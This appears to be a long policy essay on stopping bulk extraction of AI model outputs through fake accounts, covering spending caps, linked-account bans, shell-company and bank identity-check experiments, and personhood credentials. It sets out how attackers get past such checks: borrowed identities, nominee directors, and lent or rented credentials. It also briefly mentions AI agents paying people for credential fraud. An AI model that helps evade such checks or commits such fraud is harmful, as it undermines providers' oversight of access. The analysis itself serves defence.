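Spending caps don't slow an attacker much within the month. A Start-tier organization can receive 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5.2. At that rate, it would reach 5 million tokens in 50 minutes and its $500 cap in just over two hours. Anthropic may reject requests from organizations whose usage rises sharply, so a new account probably couldn't run at full speed from the start. Even so, a monitoring team that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning may be too late to stop them. Lower per-minute limits during an account's first days would give the team more time.

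Among honest customers, spending caps most hurt new ones whose product suddenly becomes popular. When a Start-tier organization spends $500 in a month, its requests fail until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. A small company that reached the limit mid-month could lose its website chatbot for two weeks, while the rule would hardly affect a large, established customer.

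### Closing accounts sooner

If the seller closes each account after 500,000 tokens instead of 5 million, the surcharge rises tenfold. The API bill per account falls to $20, so a ten-cent phone check adds 0.5%, a $50 borrowed identity 250% and a company 10,000%. Closing accounts this quickly makes borrowed identities a serious expense, but phone checks still add too little to matter.

Closing accounts sooner means deciding on less evidence. Suppose a seller has a million new accounts, 1% of which belong to attackers, and an early warning system that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The seller will close 9,000 attackers' accounts and 9,900 honest ones. If it waits until it has enough evidence to cut false alarms to 0.1%, fewer than 1,000 honest customers lose their accounts, but the attackers keep theirs for longer. The same problem arises whenever honest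 accounts greatly outnumber fake ones.

Anthropic's ban statistics fit this worry. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. In the second half it banned 1.45 million, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans, about eight times as many bans and 25 times as many reversals as in the previous six months. The share of banned users who appealed stayed near 3.5%, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

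The most likely explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban as it banned more people. Alternatively, it may have become more generous on appeal, or one faulty batch of bans could account for many of the reversals. The totals cover every kind of ban, not only those for fake accounts.

A seller can also err by leaving fake accounts open. In the study of account sales, social media platforms had acted on only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts that researchers identified. An account that nobody closes has no fixed *T*, and the surcharge on it keeps shrinking as the attacker uses it.

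### Closing linked accounts together

An attacker with many accounts can lose all of them when the seller catches one, if the seller can tell which accounts belong together. Honest customers don't face this risk.

Suppose every token carries the same small risk of detection, so that an account yields 5 million tokens on average. Ten accounts run separately yield an average of 50 million in total. If the seller closes all ten as soon as it detects any one, the group yields only 5 million on average, because the risk per token is the same whichever account uses it. Each account then yields an average of 500,000 tokens, and the surcharge per token is ten times as high.

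Linking *k* accounts multiplies the surcharge by *k*. With a thousand linked accounts, even the ten-cent phone check adds 50% to the bill, and the borrowed identity adds 25,000%. A fully linked network of any size gets no more, on average, than a single account. Linking does more than any other measure in the model to make cheap identities worthless, and it doesn't require anyone to show identity documents.

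It does require the seller to find the links. Maleki and colleagues point out that sharing, which saves an attacker money, can also leave a visible trail. Three accounts on one phone number are cheaper than three on separate numbers, but the seller can see the shared number. An attacker can avoid such links by paying for separate numbers, cards and network connections, but this raises *c*, so the seller still benefits.

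The accounts in some networks have few detectable links to one another. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts on a website for small paid jobs for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Different real people had created them, so a method that looks for accounts made by one person would have failed. Signs of common control can still appear later. Some clients told all their workers to use the same password, and accounts under one controller may send synchronized traffic, as Anthropic says DeepSeek's did.

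Shared payment cards and internet addresses also link people who have done nothing wrong. A university may send thousands of students' traffic through a few addresses, and a consultancy may pay for several clients' accounts with one card. If the seller treats such linked accounts as a network, one student's misuse could get the others banned. A mistaken ban would then affect the whole group rather than one account, so the harm grows with the group's size.

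A seller can reduce the damage by requiring stronger evidence for larger groups. It could also slow the linked accounts during an investigation, or ask each holder to verify separately. The innocent students would be delayed by an afternoon but keep their accounts. An attacker would have to find a real person for each account or give it up.

### Charging for time as well as entry

These surcharges all shrink as accounts get older, because the attacker pays for each identity only once. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should charge for every identity in every period it stays active. If a lender wants $50 for each identity check and the account spends $500 a month, a single check at sign-up adds 0.8% to the account's spending over a year. Monthly checks would add 10%, or $600.

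Repeating a check doesn't by itself make it expensive to hold many accounts. An attacker who still has the phone number can pass a repeated phone check at no extra cost, although one who bought only a single code may have lost access to the number. Other recurring checks fail because one payment covers many accounts or because the task is trivial. In the researchers' tests, one processor core kept about 80,000 identities active when each only had to send a signed message every two seconds.

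A later design builds on Douceur's puzzles and removes some of their weaknesses. In each period, every identity must complete a calculation by the same deadline. The calculation depends on the identity's own key, so one answer can't be used for two identities, and on a random value published at the start of the period, so nobody can start early. Its steps must run in order, so extra processors don't speed it up. By the deadline, the slowest computer the system supports can complete one calculation, and an ordinary processor can complete only two to eight. An attacker with 24,000 accounts would therefore need at least 3,000 ordinary processors running at once.

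That is a limit for a network of volunteers, but it would hardly hinder someone with an AI budget. Maleki and colleagues estimate that each identity costs less than one cent per month at current cloud prices, or less than $240 a month for 24,000 accounts. An AI company that wanted to raise attackers' costs would have to require something scarcer than computing time, such as a living person's attention.

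Repeated checks of that kind are also the hardest on honest users. A monthly selfie would take only a few minutes, but it would give a customer twelve chances a year to fail. A business whose software runs unattended would need someone on hand to pass the check before its API key stopped working. The seller could limit this burden by repeating the check only for accounts that have become unusually productive, since their surcharge has fallen furthest.

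## What company formation and banking show about customer checks

In the cost model, a company cost $2,000, by far the most of any identity on the list. Real companies can cost much less. Corporate service providers register them for clients, sometimes within hours and for as little as a few hundred dollars. Many of these are shell companies, which exist in law but have no staff and make no product. Most have lawful uses, such as holding property. But if nobody recorded who owns a shell company, it can open accounts and sign contracts for a person investigators can't find.

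The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure authorities can find out who really owns any company. In practice this has depended mostly on company-formation providers asking their customers for ID. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers to test whether providers do ask. Their results are unusually good evidence about know-your-customer rules because the providers didn't know anyone was testing them.

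### Shopping for an untraceable company

*Global Shell Games* describes an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 requests in their names to 3,773 company formation providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to reduce his taxes and limit his liability, and stressed confidentiality. He asked about the price and, in nearly every version of the email, which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers varied the consultant's background and assigned the versions at random, so that differences in the answers would come from the emails rather than from which providers received them.

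A provider passed if it required a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a notarized scan of a passport. It partly passed if it asked for weaker evidence, and failed if it offered to set up a company without any ID. One provider in the US required only a name for the new company.

In 48% of the replies, the provider didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% in which it asked for none. In many of the other replies, the provider declined the business, so the remaining 52% can't all be counted as passes. Totals the team published later imply that among providers willing to form a company, about a third asked for certified ID and 30% asked for nothing.

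About half the providers in the international sample never replied, and neither did 77% of those in a separate US sample. If they had kept quiet because the customer looked suspicious, the percentages above would make the system look worse than it is. To check, the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless email asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had little to do with suspicion of the customer.

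The researchers also calculated a more forgiving measure, the "Dodgy Shopping Count", which counts a provider's failure to reply as a success. It is the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without ID. In the international sample, 8.4% of requests produced such an offer, so the count was 1/0.084, or about 12, which is few enough for anyone with an email account to attempt.

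The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Most governments would have predicted the opposite. No provider approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to set up a company without ID. In the US sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for certified documents.

Findley and colleagues attribute the difference to regulation. Several countries with near-perfect records licensed and audited providers, whereas the US didn't regulate them. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't assign regulation at random, and a tax haven has other reasons to be careful, since a scandal could damage its main industry.

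The experiment may understate how often providers ask for ID, because the researchers never bought a company and some providers might have asked later, when the customer came to pay. It also did not test how well providers examine documents, because the researchers submitted no forged passports.

### When the customer looked risky

Under FATF rules, providers should check riskier customers more closely. To test whether they do, the researchers varied the consultants' profiles. Some posed a corruption risk because they came from countries such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. Others looked like possible financiers of terrorism because they were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Another group was low-risk but offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table shows the results for the international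 sample as shares of all requests.

| Customer | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra payment | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

A customer who looked corrupt was as likely to get a company without ID as one who looked harmless, but the terrorism profile raised the Dodgy Shopping Count from 11.5 to 18.5. Even so, one provider offered a customer with that profile an anonymous company for an extra $25.

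Findley and colleagues emphasise that providers demanded certified ID less often from risky customers. That is true as a share of all requests, but nearly all of the drop occurred because obvious warning signs led some providers not to reply. The warning signs hardly made the other providers check more carefully. Among those who replied, 34% asked the low-risk customer for certified ID, compared with 33% for the customer who posed a corruption risk and 37% for the one who posed a terrorism risk.

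Offers to pay extra had more influence. They reduced the share of responding providers that demanded certified ID from 34% to 28%, although the share that asked for no ID also fell somewhat. Telling providers about the FATF rules made almost no difference. In the US, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules cut offers to form a company without ID from 11.1% of requests to 7.6%, mostly because fewer providers replied.

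### Ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The share of requests that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while the share that led to an offer without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. A customer needed about ten attempts to get an untraceable company, compared with eleven a decade earlier.

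The researchers hesitate to say that compliance got worse, because they searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. But governments tightened the rules in the intervening years, and it is hard to see any benefit from that in these numbers.

One possible reason is that the main reform of the decade, public registers of company owners, required owners to declare themselves but involved no proof or checks. The UK register listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Findley and colleagues present this explanation as speculation and admit that their method might miss the value of a register, since it measures only what providers ask for.

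Official inspections were no better at predicting what providers did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared part of the data from the first experiment with the grades FATF had given each country. On two of the three relevant rules, a country's grade predicted almost nothing about its providers. On the third, which concerns company ownership, grades explained less than 4% of the variation.

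Since November 2025, nobody can become a director of a UK company without verifying their identity. The rule also applies to people who control a company, for example by holding more than 25% of its shares or votes, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). About 90% of live companies had complied after a year, and the process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). These figures show that companies are completing the check, but they don't show whether crime has fallen.

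In August 2026 the US government, by contrast, permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the Treasury and said it would delete what they had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The law firm Sidley reports in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* that a group of states has sued and asked a court to stop the deletion.

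### Banks with rules and supervisors

Small, unregulated providers might be a poor guide to a large technology company. Banks are a closer match because they have compliance departments, written procedures and a lot to lose. US banks must also identify and verify the beneficial owners of their business customers, as ABA Banking Journal's *Demystifying beneficial ownership* (2022) explains.

*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) tested banks using real shell companies, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The researchers set up twelve companies in places that banks should regard very differently, from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. They then asked about 5,000 banks, up to three times each, what it would take to open an account. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity. They sent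 15,563 requests and received replies to 22.7%.

Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse the Pakistani entities and the customers who insisted on secrecy. Otherwise they treated risky and safe companies much the same. When they did react to risk, they turned the customer away instead of asking more questions. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version of the study, concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all. The 116 scholars the researchers had asked to predict the results expected much larger differences.

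The emails put the company's business at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years, and the amount made no significant difference to the banks' responses. This is evidence against greed as the explanation. The researchers think banks follow "organizational scripts", standard routines that treat every new account alike because a large institution doesn't want its junior staff improvising. They infer this from the lack of any reaction, and even $30 million over five years may be too little to matter to an international bank. But the explanation fits the finding that banks rarely adjusted their questions to the customer.

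A routine can also lead a bank to identify the wrong person. About a third of the replies that asked for ID didn't specify that it had to belong to the company's owner. The research assistant who wrote the email could have met these requests by sending her own passport.

### What carries over to AI companies

Anthropic's published requirements for businesses have the same gap. They cover the identity of the person submitting the documents but not of the company's owners, even though Anthropic's regional ban depends on who owns the company. The researchers counted a bank as non-compliant if it identified only the submitter and didn't correct this after repeated follow-up.

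Shell company providers exploit this gap by selling the services of nominees, professional stand-ins who serve as a company's director or shareholder. A nominee may do this for hundreds of companies without necessarily knowing who owns them. Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* examines how criminals use nominees to hide who controls a company. The Shanghai company in the ownership example could hire a nominee in London to front a new British firm. His passport would be real and his face would match it, so Companies House would verify his identity. If he also falsely declared that he owned the firm, the register would list him as its owner.

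An AI company that wanted to find a corporate customer's real owner would have to investigate. It would get little help from the government for American customers, since even banks now have to piece together who owns a company from other sources, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Deletes Ownership Data but Banks Keep the Risk*.

Other failures should carry over less to automated checks. Many providers failed because they didn't ask for ID, and some British banks told the regulator they had skipped extra checks because a customer was "very nice". Software that requests a passport will do so regardless of how a customer comes across. But it will also apply a poorly chosen rule consistently, and deciding which customers need a closer look will still be the hard part of the job.

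A provider that sells a shell company usually never learns what the company does, but Anthropic or OpenAI can also monitor a customer's requests for as long as the account is open, unless a cloud company runs the model or the customer has an agreement against data retention. A weak initial check therefore matters less for an AI company, which can correct the mistake when an account starts behaving like a bulk collector's. Monitoring helps least with identifying a customer's owners, because ordinary use doesn't reveal them, so an AI company isn't much better placed to identify them than the provider that formed the firm.

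An AI company can also cut off a customer at once, whereas a shell company continues to exist after the sale, whatever the provider later discovers. As the cost model showed, closing accounts quickly can compensate for shell companies being cheap to buy. But closing an account is a mild punishment compared with a bank freeze, which holds the customer's money. A banned AI customer loses perhaps some prepaid credit and keeps every answer already received.

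The third difference, the lack of a common legal duty or supervisor, is harder to judge. AI companies must comply with sanctions and export controls, but no common rule specifies which customers they must identify or how, and no regulator inspects the results. The experience of tax havens suggests that supervision would help, and that a law without inspections might not. The same goes for universities that vouch for researchers. But banks have supervisors and have paid billions in fines, and they still barely distinguished between risky and safe customers. Supervision seems better at getting firms to collect documents than at getting them to use judgment. If a law required AI companies to collect passports, they probably would, but they might not get better at telling a distiller from a start-up.

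Without a common standard, an attacker can also look for the least careful seller. This is harder than shopping for a shell company because only a few companies make the most capable models. However, cloud platforms and unauthorised relays add more places to try. Banking has had the same problem even with common rules. After regulators concentrated on large banks, those banks dropped risky customers, and illicit money moved to smaller institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018).

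The lack of a supervisor also means that outsiders know about AI companies' checks mainly from the companies' own descriptions. FATF's grades are a reason not to rely on such descriptions. Researchers could run an experiment that, like the bank study, uses no false documents or false statements. They would set up a dozen real firms with different owners and have each apply for the same access. This would show whether AI companies ask about ownership when they should, and whether they question a suspicious applicant further or just refuse it.

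### Whether imperfect checks deter people and leave a trail

Wybitul and Forrester both defend ID checks partly by arguing that they deter some attackers and help investigators find others. A check can do this without stopping every attacker.

The experiments can't measure deterrence directly, because nobody knows how many criminals never tried to buy a company. But even the customer who looked like a terrorist financier needed fewer than 19 attempts on average, which might take an afternoon. That much effort could put off someone acting on impulse, but not an organization that wants Claude for a year's work.

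Deterrence also depends on what happens to people who get caught. In the UK, failing to verify can lead to a fine or a ban on serving as a director, and the Insolvency Service published *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) after its first prosecutions. A customer who lies to an AI company can usually expect to lose an account. Someone planning a serious crime under their own name has more to fear, because the company can give the police their name and, if it has kept them, their requests.

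The argument for a trail is stronger, because a record can be useful even when the check fails. A provider that misses every warning sign but keeps a certified passport copy still gives the police somewhere to start. If it keeps nothing, the investigation may end there. One provider assured the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". In 2009, officials in Bangkok found a plane carrying North Korean weapons to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased it, and there was no record of who controlled the company.

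A trail can also lead to the wrong person. The nominee in London may not know who hired him, and even if he does, the client is in Shanghai, where neither Anthropic nor the British police can do much, so the threat of a later investigation does little to deter a barred company. The nominee's name could still help Anthropic find linked accounts. If he is the director of forty firms that all opened accounts in one month, Anthropic has a reason to examine them together. It would need other evidence before closing them, because honest businesses hire nominees too.

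These benefits have to justify the cost of checking everyone else. ABA Banking Journal cites an estimate that the US system against money laundering costs up to $8 billion a year. Large banks dropped whole groups of customers, including foreign account holders, to save the expense of examining each one. An AI company under similar pressure might refuse people with unfamiliar companies or passports from countries it considers risky, because refusing them would cost it very little and would look cautious.

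## Limiting each person to one account without learning who they are

To stop one person from opening fifty accounts, a seller only needs to know whether the person signing up has signed up before. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024), co-written by employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a way to check this without identifying anyone.

A personhood credential is a digital proof, typically stored on a phone, that its holder is a real person. The issuer, which could be a government, a nonprofit or a company, gives each person at most one. When the holder uses it, the service learns that they have a valid credential and, if they agree, that they haven't used it there before. Neither the issuer nor other services can trace that use, even if they pool their records. Cryptocurrency projects built similar systems earlier under the name "proof of personhood".

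### From enrolment to a second sign-up

When Maria applies for a credential, the issuer checks that she is a real person and hasn't already received one from it. Her phone then creates a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which never leaves the phone, and a public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. An issuer that checks passports can mark Maria's passport number as used without recording which key is hers.

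When a user signs up for an AI service, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If the phone showed her public key instead, every service would see the same key, and they could compare records and link her accounts.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green one, and a color-blind friend suspects they are identical. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them, and you repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same color, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince your friend that the colors differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red. Similarly, Maria's phone proves that it holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without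 revealing which one.

That proof alone would let Maria open a hundred accounts, because nothing connects one proof to the next. So her phone also calculates a marker, called a nullifier, from her credential and the name of the service. The same credential always produces the same marker at the same service, so the service can detect a second sign-up. The marker is different at another service, and nobody can work out the credential from either one. The service can allow each marker one account, or three, and it can ban a marker, after which Maria could return only with another credential.

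This would let a company enforce a limit like OpenAI's one organization per person without keeping passport photos to compare. But if Maria loses her phone and the issuer hasn't recorded which key is hers, it can't tell which one to cancel. If it gives her a new credential while the old one still works, she has two. To limit this problem, the issuer can store a little more about her, give her backup codes, or make credentials expire quickly so that she has two only briefly.

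Adler and colleagues relied on two limits they saw in AI systems in 2024: they couldn't pass as people offline or break the best cryptography. The cryptography will hold only until a person or an AI finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problems it relies on.

### Four ways to check that someone is new

The cryptography can't help if the issuer enrols the same man twice, so the check at enrolment matters most.

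**Government records** are a starting point because states already try to give each person one tax number or birth certificate. However, about 850 million people have no official ID, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. The European Union is building a base for such a system by requiring member states to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet will contain identification data that is unique to one person within that country.

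*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using those wallets to obtain anonymous proofs. A person shows the wallet to one issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, like signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person then spends a token at each website, which checks the signature and learns nothing else. The system has only been proposed, and the wallets aren't ready for it. To protect privacy, the current wallet design lets a user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, delete one and get another. The issuer counts tokens per pseudonym, so a person can get more tokens by making a new pseudonym. EU planners regard a version that limits pseudonyms as necessary in the long run.

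**Iris scans** are the basis of World ID, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before. World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now counts about 18 million verified people, by its own figures. However, each company that uses the system chooses whether to require a selfie, a government ID or an Orb scan, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

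World has given people its cryptocurrency, WLD, in return for a scan, including when it launched in the US in April 2025 (Weiss, 2025). *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists a Kenyan court order of May 2025 to delete biometric data and a Philippine cease-and-desist order that October, both issued because the payments had tainted people's consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had already called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World has also said in its white paper that it expects determined attackers to fool the Orb, its scanning machine.

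**Meeting in person** needs no records or scanners. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) analyzes "pseudonym parties", where people gather at a set time, the organizers close the doors, and everyone gets one credential on the way out. If every party happens at the same time, nobody can attend a second one to get another credential. It is hard to get people to turn up repeatedly at times the organizers choose. Organizers in one city could also issue credentials for people who were never there, and organizers elsewhere would struggle to notice.

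**Vouching** relies on people who already have credentials. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study with almost the same title as the original proposal, names BrightID and Proof of Humanity as systems of this kind. Friends can confirm that someone exists, but they can't easily tell whether she has only one account. Her colleagues and her running club could each honestly vouch for her under a different name. These systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

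A cheaper approach builds on something people already have. PACT, a browser project announced in June 2026, makes anonymous credentials from an existing account, subscription or phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. That would be a serious flaw for an AI company, because a phone verification can cost ten cents and hiding the number doesn't make phone numbers harder to get.

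### Real people with credentials to lend

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging these systems by what an attacker pays for a second, third or hundredth approved key. Ideally, the first key would be free and a second could not be bought at any price. In practice, an attacker can buy a second key for whatever another person charges for theirs.

The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that started in 2019 and tried to limit each person to one account. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged on at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Because of the simultaneous timing, even an unusually quick person could keep only two or three accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena from August 2019 to May 2022 and found that the puzzles kept bots out for that whole period.

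To deter people from selling accounts, Idena also locked up 20% of whatever an account earned. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment, then withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. This was more tempting with older accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that the lock-up did discourage trading.

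Idena's design didn't discourage members from renting out their accounts. Members earned between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work each round, and operators began paying people to solve the puzzles while keeping the account keys themselves. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Most accounts still had a different real person solving the puzzles each round. The finding is more believable because one of the paper's authors founded Idena and another holds its tokens, so both had reason to prefer a more favorable result.

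Idena had only several thousand members, and it caused part of the problem by paying every account. An AI company doesn't pay people to have accounts, but a reseller might.

World has had trouble of this kind too, although the reports vary in quality. In 2023 Biometric Update relayed a Chinese outlet's report that iris scans from Cambodia were on sale for under $30. It wasn't clear whether the scans were real or had worked. The company denied that there was a black market in iris scans but acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud involving World IDs. Sherwood News described a group in Berlin that reportedly paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to enrol and then took their WLD tokens, making almost $700,000. The group wanted the tokens, but its recruits could also have handed over their credentials. In 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market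 in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

The lender would present a valid credential to an AI company, open an account and give the login to someone else. Adler and colleagues expected "authentication farms" to do this wherever a service didn't limit how often people could use a credential. A limit reduces the number of accounts each lender can open, but it doesn't reveal the lending.

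They also argue that people will be reluctant to part with their only credential. That is true of someone who uses Claude every day and would lose access if the borrower got the marker banned, but someone who has never wanted a Claude account loses almost nothing. The privacy rule further reduces the lender's risk, because a ban at Anthropic can't carry over to OpenAI. One willing person could lend an account at each AI company in turn, much as one SIM card can verify accounts on many platforms.

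Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks, some of which involve credential fraud or bypassing login checks. At that price, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would cost $600,000, assuming one account per person and enough willing lenders. Finding that many lenders might be harder than paying them, whereas a phone farm can add another thousand numbers without having to persuade anyone.

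### More than one issuer

Adler and colleagues don't want a single issuer for the whole world, because it would have too much power and people who objected to its methods would have no alternative. They prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, and accept that a person could then hold a few.

In Porcelli's version, if issuer *i* gives each person *k*ᵢ tokens in a period, the number of separate visitors one person can appear to be on a site is at most

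*N* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

for the *n* issuers the site accepts. With three issuers and one token from each, *N* is 3, and an attacker who wants 24,000 accounts needs 8,000 people instead of 24,000. The formula assumes that every issuer is honest. One corrupt issuer could create as many fake people as it liked, and the site's only remedy would be to stop accepting its credentials, including those of its honest users.

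A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two countries that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether another issuer has already accepted it. Both measures reduce the choice that justified having several issuers.

### Expiry, repeat checks and caps

If a credential expires every month, a thief can't use it for long, and a buyer has to keep paying the seller for each identity, as with the monthly checks in the cost model. Expiry doesn't stop someone who is willing to keep renewing a credential they lend out.

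Expiry can also undo bans. If Maria's renewed credential contains a new secret, it produces a new marker, and a service that banned her old marker won't recognise her. The ban lasts only if the renewed credential keeps the old secret or something derived from it. Porcelli's simpler tokens have no marker, so a service can use them to limit how many visits a person makes but not to ban a particular person.

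World offers a more direct check that compares a live selfie with the picture the Orb took at enrolment. Its Zoom feature, available to business customers since October, also compares both with the video from the call. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. A person who bought someone else's World ID would fail. The check suits video calls because the other participants can see the person who passed it. An API request doesn't show who is making it, so someone can still rent out their account if they stay available to take the selfies.

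The picture for the Zoom check stays on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a separate draft design in which face-matching software runs on a protected cloud server and signs the result. A zero-knowledge proof then ties that result to the user's credential and to the service's request. An AI company could use this to check whether the user is still the person who enrolled, without receiving a photograph. The server would still process the image of the user's face, so users would have to trust whoever runs it.

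Usage caps limit how much someone can do with a lent credential. A seller could limit how many tokens each marker uses in a month, across all its accounts, so that a bulk collector would need to recruit more people to get more tokens. The cap would work even if the seller caught none of them, but it would also stop an honest programmer who had a busy month.

Two proposals would make lending a credential riskier for the lender. One reveals a token's owner if the token is used more than a set number of times in one place. The other lets the borrower steal the lender's secret, to discourage people from lending to strangers. Porcelli notes that neither is part of an existing standard. The second would do little to deter someone who enrolled only to rent out the credential and had nothing else attached to it.

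### What an AI company still wouldn't know

A seller can't learn from a personhood credential why a customer wants the model. Someone planning a poisoning needs only one account, and can open it with an honestly obtained credential. But Adler and colleagues allow people to combine the credential with others, so a virologist might prove anonymously that she holds a biosafety certificate. That could replace part of a legitimacy check if the certificate's issuer took part.

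The credential doesn't show the seller who owns a customer's company either. Every engineer at the Munich firm with the Shanghai parent could present a valid credential, and Anthropic's regional ban would still apply to all of them. The credential is also designed to hide nationality, though the European version leaks a little information. A token shows which issuer signed it, so if each country has its own issuer, the site can identify the country. Since the wallets are for residents, that is a clue to where someone lives, not to their citizenship.

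The seller would also lose some useful evidence. A marker, unlike a passport on file, doesn't let it give the police a name or notice that one director fronts forty firms, so it would have to find linked accounts through payments and traffic. Paying customers may be less anonymous than this suggests, because most of them pay with a card in their name. Mistaken bans would also be worse, because an innocent customer can often open another account today, but a banned marker would keep them out until somebody corrected the mistake.

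Businesses are the most awkward case. A company with 5,000 programmers may need thousands of seats under one contract, and its software may send requests with no person present. If the seller treats the company as one person, a single credential covers everyone but confirms only that one employee is real. If the seller asks every employee for a credential, a contractor with two clients needs two accounts, which the limit forbids, and staff may have already used their one account at home. If the seller exempts companies, attackers will form companies to avoid the limit. The seller could set a separate allowance for work accounts, but it would then need to check which businesses are real.

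The credentials suit free trials much better. Adler and colleagues mention that services want to give each person credit for computing costs only once, and that bots tend to drain it. To offer a trial, the company doesn't need to know the person's name or reasons, and a lent credential costs it only a few dollars.

AI companies don't yet appear to use personhood credentials even to limit each person to one account. World's partners include Zoom, DocuSign, Okta and Vercel, according to Axios, and Tinder, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that World began offering tools for banks and for verifying AI agents in October, but it named no bank as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for a physical photo ID when they verify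 a person, and neither lists a personhood credential among its accepted documents, even though Altman has a role in both OpenAI and World.

A company that required a World ID today would turn away most of its customers, since only 18 million people have one and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions. A company could avoid this by reserving free credit for people with a credential, because everyone else could still pay.
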